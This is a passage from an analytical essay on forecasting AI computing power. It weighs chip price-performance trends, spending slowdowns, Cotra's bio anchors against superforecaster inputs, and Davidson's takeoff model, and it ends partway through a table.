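In this formula, the price of computing rises when demand (D) grows faster than supply (Q), and production cost has no effect as long as the price stays above it. If supply grows 2.5-fold in a year while demand grows fourfold, and ε is 1.5, the price rises by 37%, even if every new chip costs less per FLOP to make than the one it replaces. If demand only doubles, the price falls by 14%.

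Better AI models raise D because an hour on the same chip becomes more useful. This is probably why H100 rents rose during 2026, four years after the chip's release. Owners of old chips benefit along with Nvidia, since customers who can't get a B200 will pay more for an H100.

A shortage of one component can also raise the production cost. If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price to $30 per GB, a B200 would cost about $3,600 more to make, including the memory lost in failed packages. If Nvidia passed on only that increase, a $35,000 price would rise by about 10%, but keeping an 80% margin would raise it by $18,000.

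High prices eventually attract more production, but upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building a new one takes four or five. Scarcity can therefore keep prices well above the long-run trend until around 2030, particularly if SK Hynix's chief executive is right about memory. A forecast for 2028 needs an estimate of how many chips the industry can make and who will be bidding for them. By 2040, supply will have had time to catch up with demand, and prices should depend much more on production costs and competition.

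## Will chips keep improving after about 2030?

Most of the recent growth in AI computing power came from higher spending, and spending can't keep rising at the same pace for long. Once its growth slows, further growth in computing power will depend mainly on how much more computation each dollar buys. Some forecasters expect computation per dollar to keep improving by about 40% a year until 2045, while others think progress could nearly stop.

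### What happens when spending levels off

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) compares the systems that train leading AI models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, making it roughly 160 times as fast as the GPT-4 system, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a leading system rose 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. If this continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks $770 billion is out of reach unless AI first passes important capability thresholds.

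If spending on the largest system stops growing, its speed can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. The time needed for a 2,000-fold gain is

**years = ln 2,000 ÷ ln(growth per year)**

A 2,000-fold gain takes six years at 3.55-fold a year, from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold gain would take about 22.5 years, until about 2050.

Nesov presents this as a scenario in which AI is not a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Spending has kept rising, and in 2026 demand was strong enough to raise rental prices for four-year-old chips. The scenario's date may therefore be too early, but the same arithmetic applies whenever spending levels off.

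Another commenter on the post expects developers to need two or three years to make full use of the computers they already have, so a slowdown in 2029 would not become obvious in AI itself until 2031 or 2032.

### Is 40% a year realistic until 2045?

The most detailed case for continued progress comes from romeo, a commenter who worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He divides price-performance into two factors:

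**FLOP/s per dollar = FLOP/s per mm² of silicon × mm² per dollar**

He estimates that speed per square millimetre has grown about 1.35-fold a year at constant precision. He attributes 1.25-fold a year to denser transistors and 1.1-fold to better chip design. The A100 and the B200 support the overall estimate, since 16-bit speed per square millimetre rose 3.7-fold in the four years between them, or 1.39-fold a year.

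If nobody builds AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities) by 2045, romeo expects density to grow by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2 a year. Occasional larger advances and better designs would raise the growth in speed per square millimetre to a factor of about 1.25. He also expects each dollar to buy 1.1 times as much silicon each year, because Nvidia's margin will shrink and manufacturing will get about 5% cheaper. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.1 gives a yearly growth factor of 1.375 for speed per dollar, which he rounds to 1.4.

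The second factor looks too optimistic. It includes a one-time fourfold saving from lower margins, but Nvidia's chips are only part of what a data centre costs. Nesov cites SemiAnalysis figures of $22 billion for the chips out of about $50 billion for each gigawatt of capacity. At Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of 73%, its margin is about a third of the total, and removing all of it would make the data centre only about 1.5 times cheaper. Nesov estimates the margin at only a quarter of the total.

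Silicon has also been getting more expensive per square millimetre, and Nesov doubts that its cost will start falling, because wafers keep getting more complicated to make. The effect is limited because logic dies are only a small part of the cost of making a B200, but it's hard to see where a steady 5% saving would come from.

The table shows how these objections change the time needed for a 2,000-fold gain. The last three rows include a 1.5-fold saving on margins, spread over 20 years. The last two also use imec's roadmap, in which density grows by 10% a year, and keep the 1.1-fold annual gain from design.

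| Case | Growth per year | Years for a 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's 2022–2028 trend, with rising spending | 3.55× | 6 |
| romeo's price-performance estimate, flat spending | 1.4× | 22.5 |
| Smaller saving on margins | 1.34× | 26 |
| imec's density as well | 1.30× | 29 |
| No fall in manufacturing costs either | 1.235× | 36 |

Even in the last row, price-performance doubles about every three years, so progress would be slow but would continue. These cases leave out lower precision and cheaper memory, which could speed up growth somewhat.

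Spending may not stay flat either. romeo suggested estimating training compute from supply instead, by multiplying chip speed per square millimetre by the chip area produced worldwide and the share used in one training run. After the slowdown, he expects production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year.

Nesov reached nearly the same answer by looking at budgets. Adjusted for inflation, the largest technology companies now spend three to four times as much on equipment each year as the largest dot-com projects cost around 2000. He assumed a similar increase for AI, so that a company in 2050 could spend three times the $140 billion of 2028 each year and put two years' spending into one system. That sixfold increase equals about five years of progress at 1.4-fold a year, which moves the second 2,000-fold gain from 2050 to 2045. In his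 scenario, however, many AI companies fail in the early 2030s, and investment then recovers from a lower level.

### Would progress stop if research budgets did?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, thinks even Nesov's 1.4-fold growth may be too high. Chip companies have kept density rising by spending ever more on research. If AI chip sales stop growing, research funding will too, and Todd would then expect efficiency gains to fall to nearly zero. Slower spending would slow AI both because developers would buy fewer chips and because the chips would improve less.

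This is a serious objection, but "nearly zero" goes too far, because a level budget still pays for as much research as before. Under the relationship Bloom and colleagues found, density would still be growing by 15% a year after twenty years of constant effort. A level budget would produce almost no improvement only if progress became much harder than it was between 1971 and 2014.

Todd also offered a counterargument to his own view, which is that phones and other products might pay for the research. AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so other buyers still provide most of the demand for new processes. But if AI keeps growing, those buyers' share will shrink, and a collapse in AI spending around 2030 would hurt chipmakers much more than one today.

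Nesov answered that he uses 1.4-fold growth as a starting point for adjustments rather than as a confident prediction. Price-performance has kept improving for decades, even though it was always hard to predict what would sustain it next. The enormous purchases of the 2020s might lead to better chips in the 2030s, because new manufacturing methods take many years to develop. He accepted that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled.

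Part of the disagreement is about whether one-time gains should count. Brian Chau's *Diminishing returns in machine learning part 1 hardware* identifies the switch to GPUs as one of the main advances in machine-learning hardware. The switch made training and running models several times faster almost immediately, but it can't be repeated. Nesov replies to this kind of argument that much of Moore's law was probably built from such gains. That is a good reason not to assume progress will end when the current techniques run out, but it doesn't help much in predicting how fast the next ones will arrive.

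### A 2021 case for more room

"Moore's Law is not dead," wrote Veedrac in *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts by a pseudonymous writer on hardware. Veedrac's 2021 essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* makes the argument in full. Density rose more than 30 million-fold over 50 years, with remarkably few interruptions, while experts repeatedly predicted that the trend was about to end. (The essay describes this as a doubling every 2.5 years, but a 30 million-fold gain over 50 years is a doubling every two.)

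The essay relied on the industry roadmap for progress until about 2028, after which manufacturers would stack transistors in layers. Veedrac estimated from the roadmap that chips would have a billion transistors per square millimetre by about 2028, about 20 times as many as Nvidia's 2020 chips. That now looks far too high. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, has about 210 million per square millimetre if its silicon covers the same area as Blackwell's, and TSMC expects its 2028 process to be only about 20% denser than its newest one.

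Veedrac also expected a new kind of memory to replace DRAM, the standard type, probably within the decade. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, which needs a minimum area to hold enough charge. In 2022, Intel stopped developing 3D XPoint, one of the alternatives the essay lists. High-bandwidth memory is still made of stacked DRAM in 2026.

The essay has been more accurate about the size of AI systems. Veedrac argued that developers could keep building bigger systems for as long as they could pay for them, because only neighbouring parts of a model need to exchange data quickly. Training systems have since grown much as Veedrac expected.

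### The dispute over energy

Several readers thought Veedrac had neglected energy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, asked whether electricity, upkeep and rent might make up over 90% of the cost of training within ten years. If so, cheaper chips would hardly lower the price. Veedrac replied that energy costs were already significant but wouldn't dominate to that extent this decade, and that designers could save energy by running chips more slowly. Kokotajlo deferred to him. Veedrac has been right so far, since electricity is still only about 7% of the cost of running an AI data centre.

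Another commenter made the stronger objection that GPUs were already limited by power, so doubling the number of transistors without making them more efficient would just leave more of the chip switched off at any moment. Engineers call these idle areas dark silicon. He gave a 65% chance that chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. He expected better transistors to contribute a factor of two to the tenfold gain, and low-precision matrix circuits a factor of five.

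Veedrac answered that GPUs run well past their most efficient speed. Halving a desktop GPU's power reduces its performance only slightly, which is why Nvidia can use the same silicon in laptops. A designer with twice as many transistors could therefore run all of them more slowly and still get more work from the same power. Veedrac also thought engineers could remove much more heat than they did at the time.

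Both predictions have held up fairly well. The A100 draws up to 400 watts, while a GB200 uses 1,200 watts per chip and is liquid-cooled, so the limit on heat was not as firm as the commenter suggested. But his efficiency forecast is on course. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 four years earlier, and the same pace would bring a tenfold gain in about 2028. Extra cooling lets a chip run faster, but it doesn't reduce the energy each operation needs. The commenter's argument therefore matters more in the long run, especially if hardware becomes cheap enough for electricity to be most of the cost.

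### What abstract models leave out

An entry in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest criticised forecasts such as Cotra's from the perspective of the semiconductor industry. Its author accepted that extending broad trends is usually the best way to forecast decades ahead. But he argued that the models treat some of their most important inputs too briefly, and that forecasters should first learn how the industry works.

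The chip industry is a useful precedent for AI because engineers have used better computers to design better chips for decades. Despite this feedback loop, the industry has outgrown the world economy at a fairly steady rate, without the sustained acceleration that some models of AI predict. At this scale, the difficulty is making each idea work reliably in billions of devices, using machines built for a particular process, rather than a shortage of ideas, which might limit a research laboratory.

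Specialisation also makes it harder to change direction. A chip designed for today's neural networks may be poor at running a different kind of AI, and a factory set up for silicon can't quickly switch to another material. According to the critique, private companies may also not earn enough to pay for the next generation of factories if free or publicly owned AI systems keep prices low.

One reply to this critique is that AI could do much of the work of engineers, which earlier computers could not. The author recognised this difference. Another reply is that the critique offers no growth rate to replace those in the models. It gives forecasters good reasons to allow for slower progress, but not enough evidence to estimate how much slower.

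### Could factories make enough chips?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate a 46% chance that the world will greatly expand its production of chips and power by 2043. They multiply this by nine other probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that year. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the 46% applies to a world that already has the necessary algorithms and can run them for less than $25 an hour per human worker replaced.

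Their best argument is that a new chip factory takes four or five years to plan and build, which left time for only about four successive rounds of construction between their 2023 paper and 2043. But AI that could do nearly any job for $25 an hour would give companies an extraordinary incentive to build factories. They could build many at once, and would probably expand production well before the technology was finished, as they are doing now.

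How much chip production has to grow depends on how many chips each artificial worker needs. A billion artificial workers would require about 67 times the computing power that companies had bought by the end of 2025 if each needed one H100, and about 6,700 times as much if each needed 100.

| Chips per worker | If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year | If it grows 1.56-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
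| 1 H100 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 100 H100s | 2035 | 2045 |

The 2043 deadline is a problem only in the last case, which combines AI that needs a lot of computation with a slowdown like Nesov's. A 46% chance of expanding production in time therefore seems too low, unless AI needs far more computation than these examples assume.

### New kinds of hardware

Some forecasters expect a new technology to take over when silicon reaches its limits. The main candidates in 2026 are at very different stages of development, and none can yet replace ordinary chips for training AI at a lower cost.

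Optical computing uses light for arithmetic. A processor can represent a number as the brightness of a beam, dim the beam by a set fraction to multiply the number, and add several results by directing their beams onto one detector. The light needs little energy, but the processor must convert every number from digital form and back. In 2025, the American company Lightmatter reported a processor that ran ordinary neural networks accurately and performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, less than 60% of an H100's peak efficiency. This is an advance for optical computing, but it is far from the gain of several orders of magnitude that Cotra's ceiling would require.

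Optical links between chips are much closer to wide use. In 2021, one company already offered a small add-on chip that could send two trillion bits per second up to two kilometres over fibre. Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics in 2025. Such links can raise utilisation and save energy in large clusters, but they don't make arithmetic on each chip cheaper.

Manufacturers already make three-dimensional chips by stacking memory, and they also place memory on top of processors. Stacking many layers of logic is much harder. Veedrac imagined a block 30 mm square and 4 mm thick, with 100 layers and a billion transistors per square millimetre of each layer. It would hold about 90 trillion transistors, more than 400 times as many as a B300.

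That block would need 90,000 mm² of finished silicon, which is more than a whole wafer, so stacking alone would not make its transistors cheaper. Veedrac pointed to flash memory, which already had 144 layers, but manufacturers cut through many layers of flash at once, while each layer of logic needs its own detailed pattern. Heat is an even bigger obstacle. If every layer used as much power per square millimetre as a B200, the block would produce about 56,000 watts.

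Stacking is more useful for shortening wires, because moving data uses more energy than arithmetic. A few layers that keep memory close to the processor could save a lot of energy even if transistors don't improve.

Imec doesn't expect new channel materials until after 2038. New chip technologies have typically taken about 15 years to go from research to production, so anything that lowers prices substantially by 2040 probably already exists as a prototype.

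### Can AI speed up chip improvement?

Forethought describes two feedback loops that could change these timetables. In the first, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes lithography machines. Better chips can then run more or better AI researchers, which design still better chips. In the second, AI and robots also build the factories and make the chips, so production grows faster.

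A rough calculation shows why the first loop could be powerful. In Bloom and colleagues' data, density doubled about 19 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed only about 17% more effort than the last. If AI did all the research, and twice as much computing power meant twice as many researchers, each doubling would increase research effort by far more than the next one required. Progress would accelerate until it reached physical limits.

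But new chips also need physical work. Designing one from scratch usually takes two to three years, and manufacturing a single chip takes at least 20 weeks. Suppose a project lasts 130 weeks and includes two trial manufacturing runs of 20 weeks each. AI that makes the other 90 weeks ten times faster would cut the project to 49 weeks, but even infinitely fast AI could not cut it below 40. Better simulation might remove one of the trial runs, which would lower the minimum to 20 weeks.

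Better design alone can't sustain fast progress for long. By romeo's estimate, it raises speed per square millimetre only 1.1-fold a year. If AI tripled the pace of design, that would rise to 1.33-fold (1.1³), and total growth from all sources would rise from about 1.35-fold to 1.66-fold a year. Dally expects better design to make chips only about ten times more efficient. If the limit for speed is also tenfold, design improving at 1.33-fold a year would reach that limit in about eight years.

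Better transistors require new manufacturing processes, and experiments and toolmaking limit how quickly these can be developed. Engineers have to etch real wafers and measure how many transistors work, and then suppliers have to build the tools in large numbers. AI could choose better experiments and find the causes of defects sooner, which might save years, but each experiment would still take as long as the wafers need to pass through the factory.

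New designs also take time to reach customers after they are announced. Nvidia announced its Rubin Ultra systems for 2027, but Nesov expected companies to install most of theirs only in 2029 (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*). Even if AI halved the time needed to design the next generation, customers might still have to wait for memory, packaging and power.

The early results are useful but small. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit planned for a future Google chip. It also made one of the main calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The second gain came from software, which developers can use on existing chips.

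Robots that build factories could eventually shorten the longest delays. Forethought estimates that energy captured on Earth leaves room for chip production to grow about 300,000-fold, by multiplying a 100-fold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power. It does not estimate when this growth would happen, and the first robot-built factories would still depend on machines from existing suppliers. AI is therefore more likely to make chips improve faster in the late 2030s than to prevent a slowdown around 2030, unless it can do most engineering work within the next few years.

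## How much do assumptions about chips change forecasts of transformative AI?

While AI budgets are still growing, slower progress in chips pushes back the forecasted date of transformative AI only modestly. If Cotra had expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, her model would reach its 2050 level of computing about four years later. Once budgets level off, the same change could cause a delay of more than a decade.

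### Cotra and the superforecasters

The figure of 4.1 years comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. Three of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, though the participants didn't use the model itself. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept Cotra's estimate of the computation needed for training.

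| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2020 report), 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

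The superforecasters' starting values are for 2024, and only 31 or 32 of them answered each question. They gave prices for particular years, and Hadshar calculated the halving time from their answers for 2024 and 2050. Their uncertainty about those prices gives a halving time of 2.6 to 7.5 years.

Part of the gap in halving times comes from the wording of the question. Tournament forecasters had to predict the retail price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor. This price leaves out savings specific to machine learning, such as lower precision and cheaper communication, which Cotra had included in her forecast.

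The rest is a real disagreement about the long run. Cotra gave more weight to new technologies such as optical computing. Some superforecasters mentioned these too, or thought the faster improvement of earlier decades might return. Others expected physical limits, scarce materials or a war over Taiwan to keep prices up, or thought designers would concentrate on memory instead of arithmetic.

Some teams also started from outdated prices, so they forecast future prices above what computing already cost at the time. Correcting this would lower their price forecasts, but it wouldn't necessarily change the halving time, which depends on the ratio between the 2024 and 2050 figures.

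The superforecasters' near-term figures soon proved too low. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the best GPUs offered 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, well above the top of the superforecasters' range for 2024 (1.5 × 10¹⁸). Cotra's 2022 figure was slightly too low. GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train in 2022, more than the superforecasters expected for any training run by the end of 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost around $400 million. Compared with that estimate, Cotra's $1 billion was 2.5 times too high and the superforecasters' $35 million was 11 times too low.

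Total spending on computing has since grown much faster than either side's forecast for the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so spending on the largest training run may not have grown as fast.

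### What the model does with each set of inputs

The table gives the probability that a developer could afford enough computation to train transformative AI by each date. The second row uses the superforecasters' median answers, and the last two use the ends of their ranges.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
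| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Their most favourable answers | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Their least favourable answers | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Hadshar found that most of the gap came from the halving time of prices and the doubling time of spending, and that spending mattered more.

To forecast spending, many of the superforecasters took the cost of recent training runs, which they put at around $10 million, and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra instead started from what a company might spend in 2040 if it believed it could build a transformative model. The largest technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow up to half their value. After allowing for the project's other costs, she arrived at $100 billion for the final training run and worked backwards to a growth rate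 for spending.

Neither method relies much on chip design, yet their results have the largest effect on the comparison. The main mistake in the superforecasters' method was probably the assumption that the incentive to spend would stay roughly the same.

When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% a year in the world economy. Most of their doubt must therefore have come from something other than the price of compute, such as whether enough computation would produce transformative AI or whether the economy could grow that fast.

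### How much of the gap comes from chips?

Ignoring all ceilings, the gain over the 25 years from 2025 to 2050 is

**gain = 2^(25 ÷ halving or doubling time)**

If prices halve every 2.5 years, they fall 1,024-fold over 25 years, which is ten halvings. If they halve every 4.1 years, they fall only 68-fold over the same period, which is 6.1 halvings. The two gains differ by a factor of 15.

Cotra's doubling time for spending also gives 1,024-fold growth, while the superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years gives 7.9-fold growth, a 130-fold difference. The superforecasters also started from a budget 29 times smaller. By 2050, the largest training run would cost about $1 trillion on Cotra's figures, about 3,700 times the superforecasters' $275 million.

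The different starting prices slightly reduce the effect of chips. The 46% comes from Cotra's 2020 report, in which a dollar buys less computation in 2025 than the superforecasters expected. By 2050, a dollar therefore buys only 8.5 times as much computation in her forecast as in theirs. With her 2022 starting price, the gap grows to 81-fold, still far smaller than the gap in spending.

The superforecasters expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every 1.6 years, which would make up for some of the shortfall. But their question was about recognising images, where progress may be easier than on transformative AI. When Hadshar slowed this rate to a halving every 2.7 years, the probabilities hardly changed.

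The next table converts these differences into dates by showing when effective compute would reach the level that Cotra's inputs give for 2050, assuming that algorithms improve by 30% a year.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3× a year | 2050 |
| Prices halve every 4.1 years | 2.0× | 2054 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 1.9× | 2058 |
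| The same, starting from $35 million | 1.9× | 2063 |

Slower chip improvement delays the forecast arrival of transformative AI by only four years because budgets are still growing and algorithms are still improving. These two factors make up much of the 15-fold shortfall, while chips continue to improve at the slower rate.

### What changes when something reaches a ceiling?

Cotra's cap on spending would be the first limit to matter. She set it at 1% of the largest economy's output, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. If the American economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of its output will be about $510 billion in 2050. A budget that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years would pass the cap in about 2047.

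After that, budgets can grow by only 3% a year, so a shortfall in chips takes longer to make up. Closing the 15-fold gap takes about six years if algorithms are still improving by 30% a year, and about 14 years if they have stopped improving.

A ceiling on chip improvement can make the halving time irrelevant. If progress stopped at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, the plateau implied by Cotra's 144-fold estimate for silicon, prices would reach that level in about 2038 on her 2020 inputs and in about 2043 on the superforecasters'. From about 2043, both forecasts would give the same price. In 2050, a dollar would buy 29 times less computation than Cotra's curve predicts.

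Software may have more room to improve than hardware. Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, compared with about six for chip technology near the Landauer limit. The software figure is speculative, but if it is roughly right, a plateau in silicon chip improvement wouldn't stop effective compute from growing.

### How slow could chips be?

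*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* allows for an even slower fall in prices than a 4.1-year halving time. Its author expects prices to halve every three to four years or more slowly, because he sees no reason for engineers to return to the earlier pace. He gives a 20% chance that the trend will speed up within 20 years and stay faster for another 30, and so an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic.

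In one reply, someone in the chip industry argues for a much larger slowdown. The cost of a leading chip factory has doubled about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire output in about 2080. To keep factories at a constant share of the economy, their cost would have to grow about six times more slowly. If cheaper computation depends entirely on more expensive factories, the time it takes for the cost of computation to halve would then rise from 3.5 years to about 20.

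| Halving time | Basis | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI's measured trend for 2023–2025 | 54× | 21,000× |
| 2.5 years | Cotra | 16× | 1,000× |
| 3.5 years | The slower trend of 2008–2018 | 7× | 140× |
| 4.1 years | Superforecasters | 5× | 68× |
| 20 years | Factory costs limited to a constant share of the economy | 1.4× | 2.4× |

The 20-year figure is best treated as a worst case. Another commenter pointed out that expensive factories also produce more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. The person from the industry agreed that smaller factories were possible but said they would be much less cost-efficient, though neither could say by how much. The calculation also leaves out gains from chip design and lower margins, which don't require larger factories.

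The commenter's argument about uncertainty is stronger. Like Hobbhahn, he objects to Cotra's use of a single halving time, and he thinks her results should be later and more spread out. A reader correctly replied that a wider range also makes early dates more likely, and as of 2026 that looks like the more important correction.

### Does the model just restate Moore's law?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly depends on one assumption, that the price of computing will keep falling. If it falls far enough, even her most demanding biological anchor eventually becomes affordable. Changing only the improvement in FLOP per dollar gives these probabilities of transformative AI by 2100:

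| Total improvement | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 860-fold (144 × 6) | 52% |
| 86,000-fold | 66% |
| 8.6 million-fold | 78% |

The table supports part of the objection. Chip progress more than doubles the probability of transformative AI, and most of the assumed improvement comes from unforeseen advances or new technologies such as optical computing. Cotra didn't estimate how much each of these would add. But the model still gives a 34% probability with no improvement in chips, because budgets grow and algorithms improve. Even unlimited free computing would raise the probability only to 88%.

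Each tenfold improvement adds about six percentage points. At that rate, the factor of 15 from the halving time in the tournament comparison (1.2 orders of magnitude) is worth about seven points, compared with a gap of 26 points between the two sides in 2050. This estimate is rough because a tenfold improvement may have a different effect in 2050 than in 2100.

Scott Alexander replied in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a forecast can be useful even if it depends on a background assumption. Cotra's forecast also assumes, for example, that no meteor hits the Earth. If chips keep improving, the model helps estimate when training would become affordable. He also thought in 2026 that AI was on track to reach human-level general abilities before Moore's law broke down, in which case the assumption about long-run chip progress would hardly have mattered.

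The meteor comparison understates the risk of a large slowdown in chip improvement. Such a slowdown is quite likely, and the transistor roadmaps already show one, whereas a meteor strike in any given century is very unlikely. The second part of the reply is better, but it depends on a forecast about AI that could be wrong. If transformative AI takes until 2060, nostalgebraist's objection will matter a great deal.

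Alexander accepted nostalgebraist's general point that one or two poorly supported numbers can decide the result of a complicated model. Nostalgebraist had briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as a second example, and Cotra's largest error turned out to be there.

### The error was in the algorithms

In 2025, John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. He focused on Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added feedback from AI progress to Cotra's approach, but most of his findings apply to both. Alexander relied on this review when he concluded that Cotra was close on FLOP per dollar but far too low on algorithmic progress. Both forecasts were also close on spending.

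By Alexander's account, the two forecasts implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved threefold. Dividing the forecast growth by the 1.3-fold expected from algorithms leaves 2.8-fold for physical compute, which was too low by a factor of only 1.3 a year. Some of that shortfall came from longer training runs, which neither forecast had included.

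Underestimating progress in algorithms can distort a forecast much more than underestimating growth in FLOP per dollar. Over five years, a forecast that assumes 1.3-fold progress in algorithms a year instead of threefold will be 65 times too low. One that assumes FLOP per dollar grows by 32% a year instead of 49% will be only 1.8 times too low.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper on image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has built. Alexander explains the error by noting that AlexNet's task was easy and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks. Cotra's adjustment also contributed, since 68% would have been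 much closer to the truth than her 30%.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are now fairly consistent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reports much faster progress of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an ability with less computation after someone else has reached it. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, so it would be risky to use the higher figure to predict when transformative AI will arrive. At threefold progress a year, algorithms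 make up for a 15-fold shortfall in chips in about two and a half years.

### Hardware in Davidson's model

Cotra's price curve depends only on the date, so chips improve at the same rate whatever happens in AI. In Davidson's model, hardware depends on investment. The model includes the share of world output that goes to chips, the share of those chips used for training, and the money, workers and computing that go into hardware research. More research makes chips more efficient, but new designs take a year to enter production.

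AI can also speed up this research. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, describes a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which speeds up hardware progress. This makes computing cheaper, which allows better AI. In a second loop, AI that earns more money attracts more investment.

At the original settings, growth in physical compute for the largest training run falls to about 25% a year after about 2029. Chips are still improving at that point, but the share of them used for training can't exceed 10%.

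Crox made two main changes to the model. He updated the growth rates to match Epoch AI's data, with hardware efficiency improving by 35–60% a year. He also lowered the training requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, because he judged that AI systems in 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

| Version of the model | AI can automate the whole economy |
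|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Updated growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Alexander gives the new date as 2030 and attributes it to Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone bring the date forward by only five or six years. The rest of the shift comes from the lower training requirement, which Crox himself called the more debatable change. More agreement about chips would do little to settle how much training compute is needed.

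Crox's most aggressive scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026. That now looks wrong, because in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. His central scenario is still possible.

Chip limits matter much more for the model's predictions about the period after AI automates research. In Crox's central scenario, hardware efficiency rises about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation. An H100 costing $30,000 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at peak, so the same gain would raise this to about 4 × 10²². That is close to the maximum under Ho and colleagues' energy estimate for today's kind of chip, even if the hardware were free. Engineers would also have to design, test and manufacture the new chips within two years, and making a single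 chip takes at least 20 weeks. The forecast of extremely fast progress after automation partly depends on this jump, but an arrival date of 2028 does not.

### Hardware in current forecasts

Some recent forecasts don't use a price curve. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, pays close attention to the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, its researchers guessed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

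A trend in task length still depends indirectly on chips. Developers used rapidly growing amounts of computing to achieve the past trend, so extending it assumes that computing will keep growing or that something else will make up for a slowdown. Going from an eight-hour task to a month of work (about 170 hours) takes 4.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four to seven months, AI would be able to do a month-long task in one and a half to two and a half years. Over two years, the difference between Cotra's and the superforecasters' halving times changes FLOP per dollar by only a factor of 1.2, so leaving out chip prices has little effect on such a short forecast.

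Epoch AI's *GATE* takes nearly the opposite approach and sets an explicit ceiling on hardware. This makes it better suited to long forecasts, but its results depend on where the ceiling is set.

| Forecast | How chips improve | What a slowdown in chips would change |
|---|---|---|
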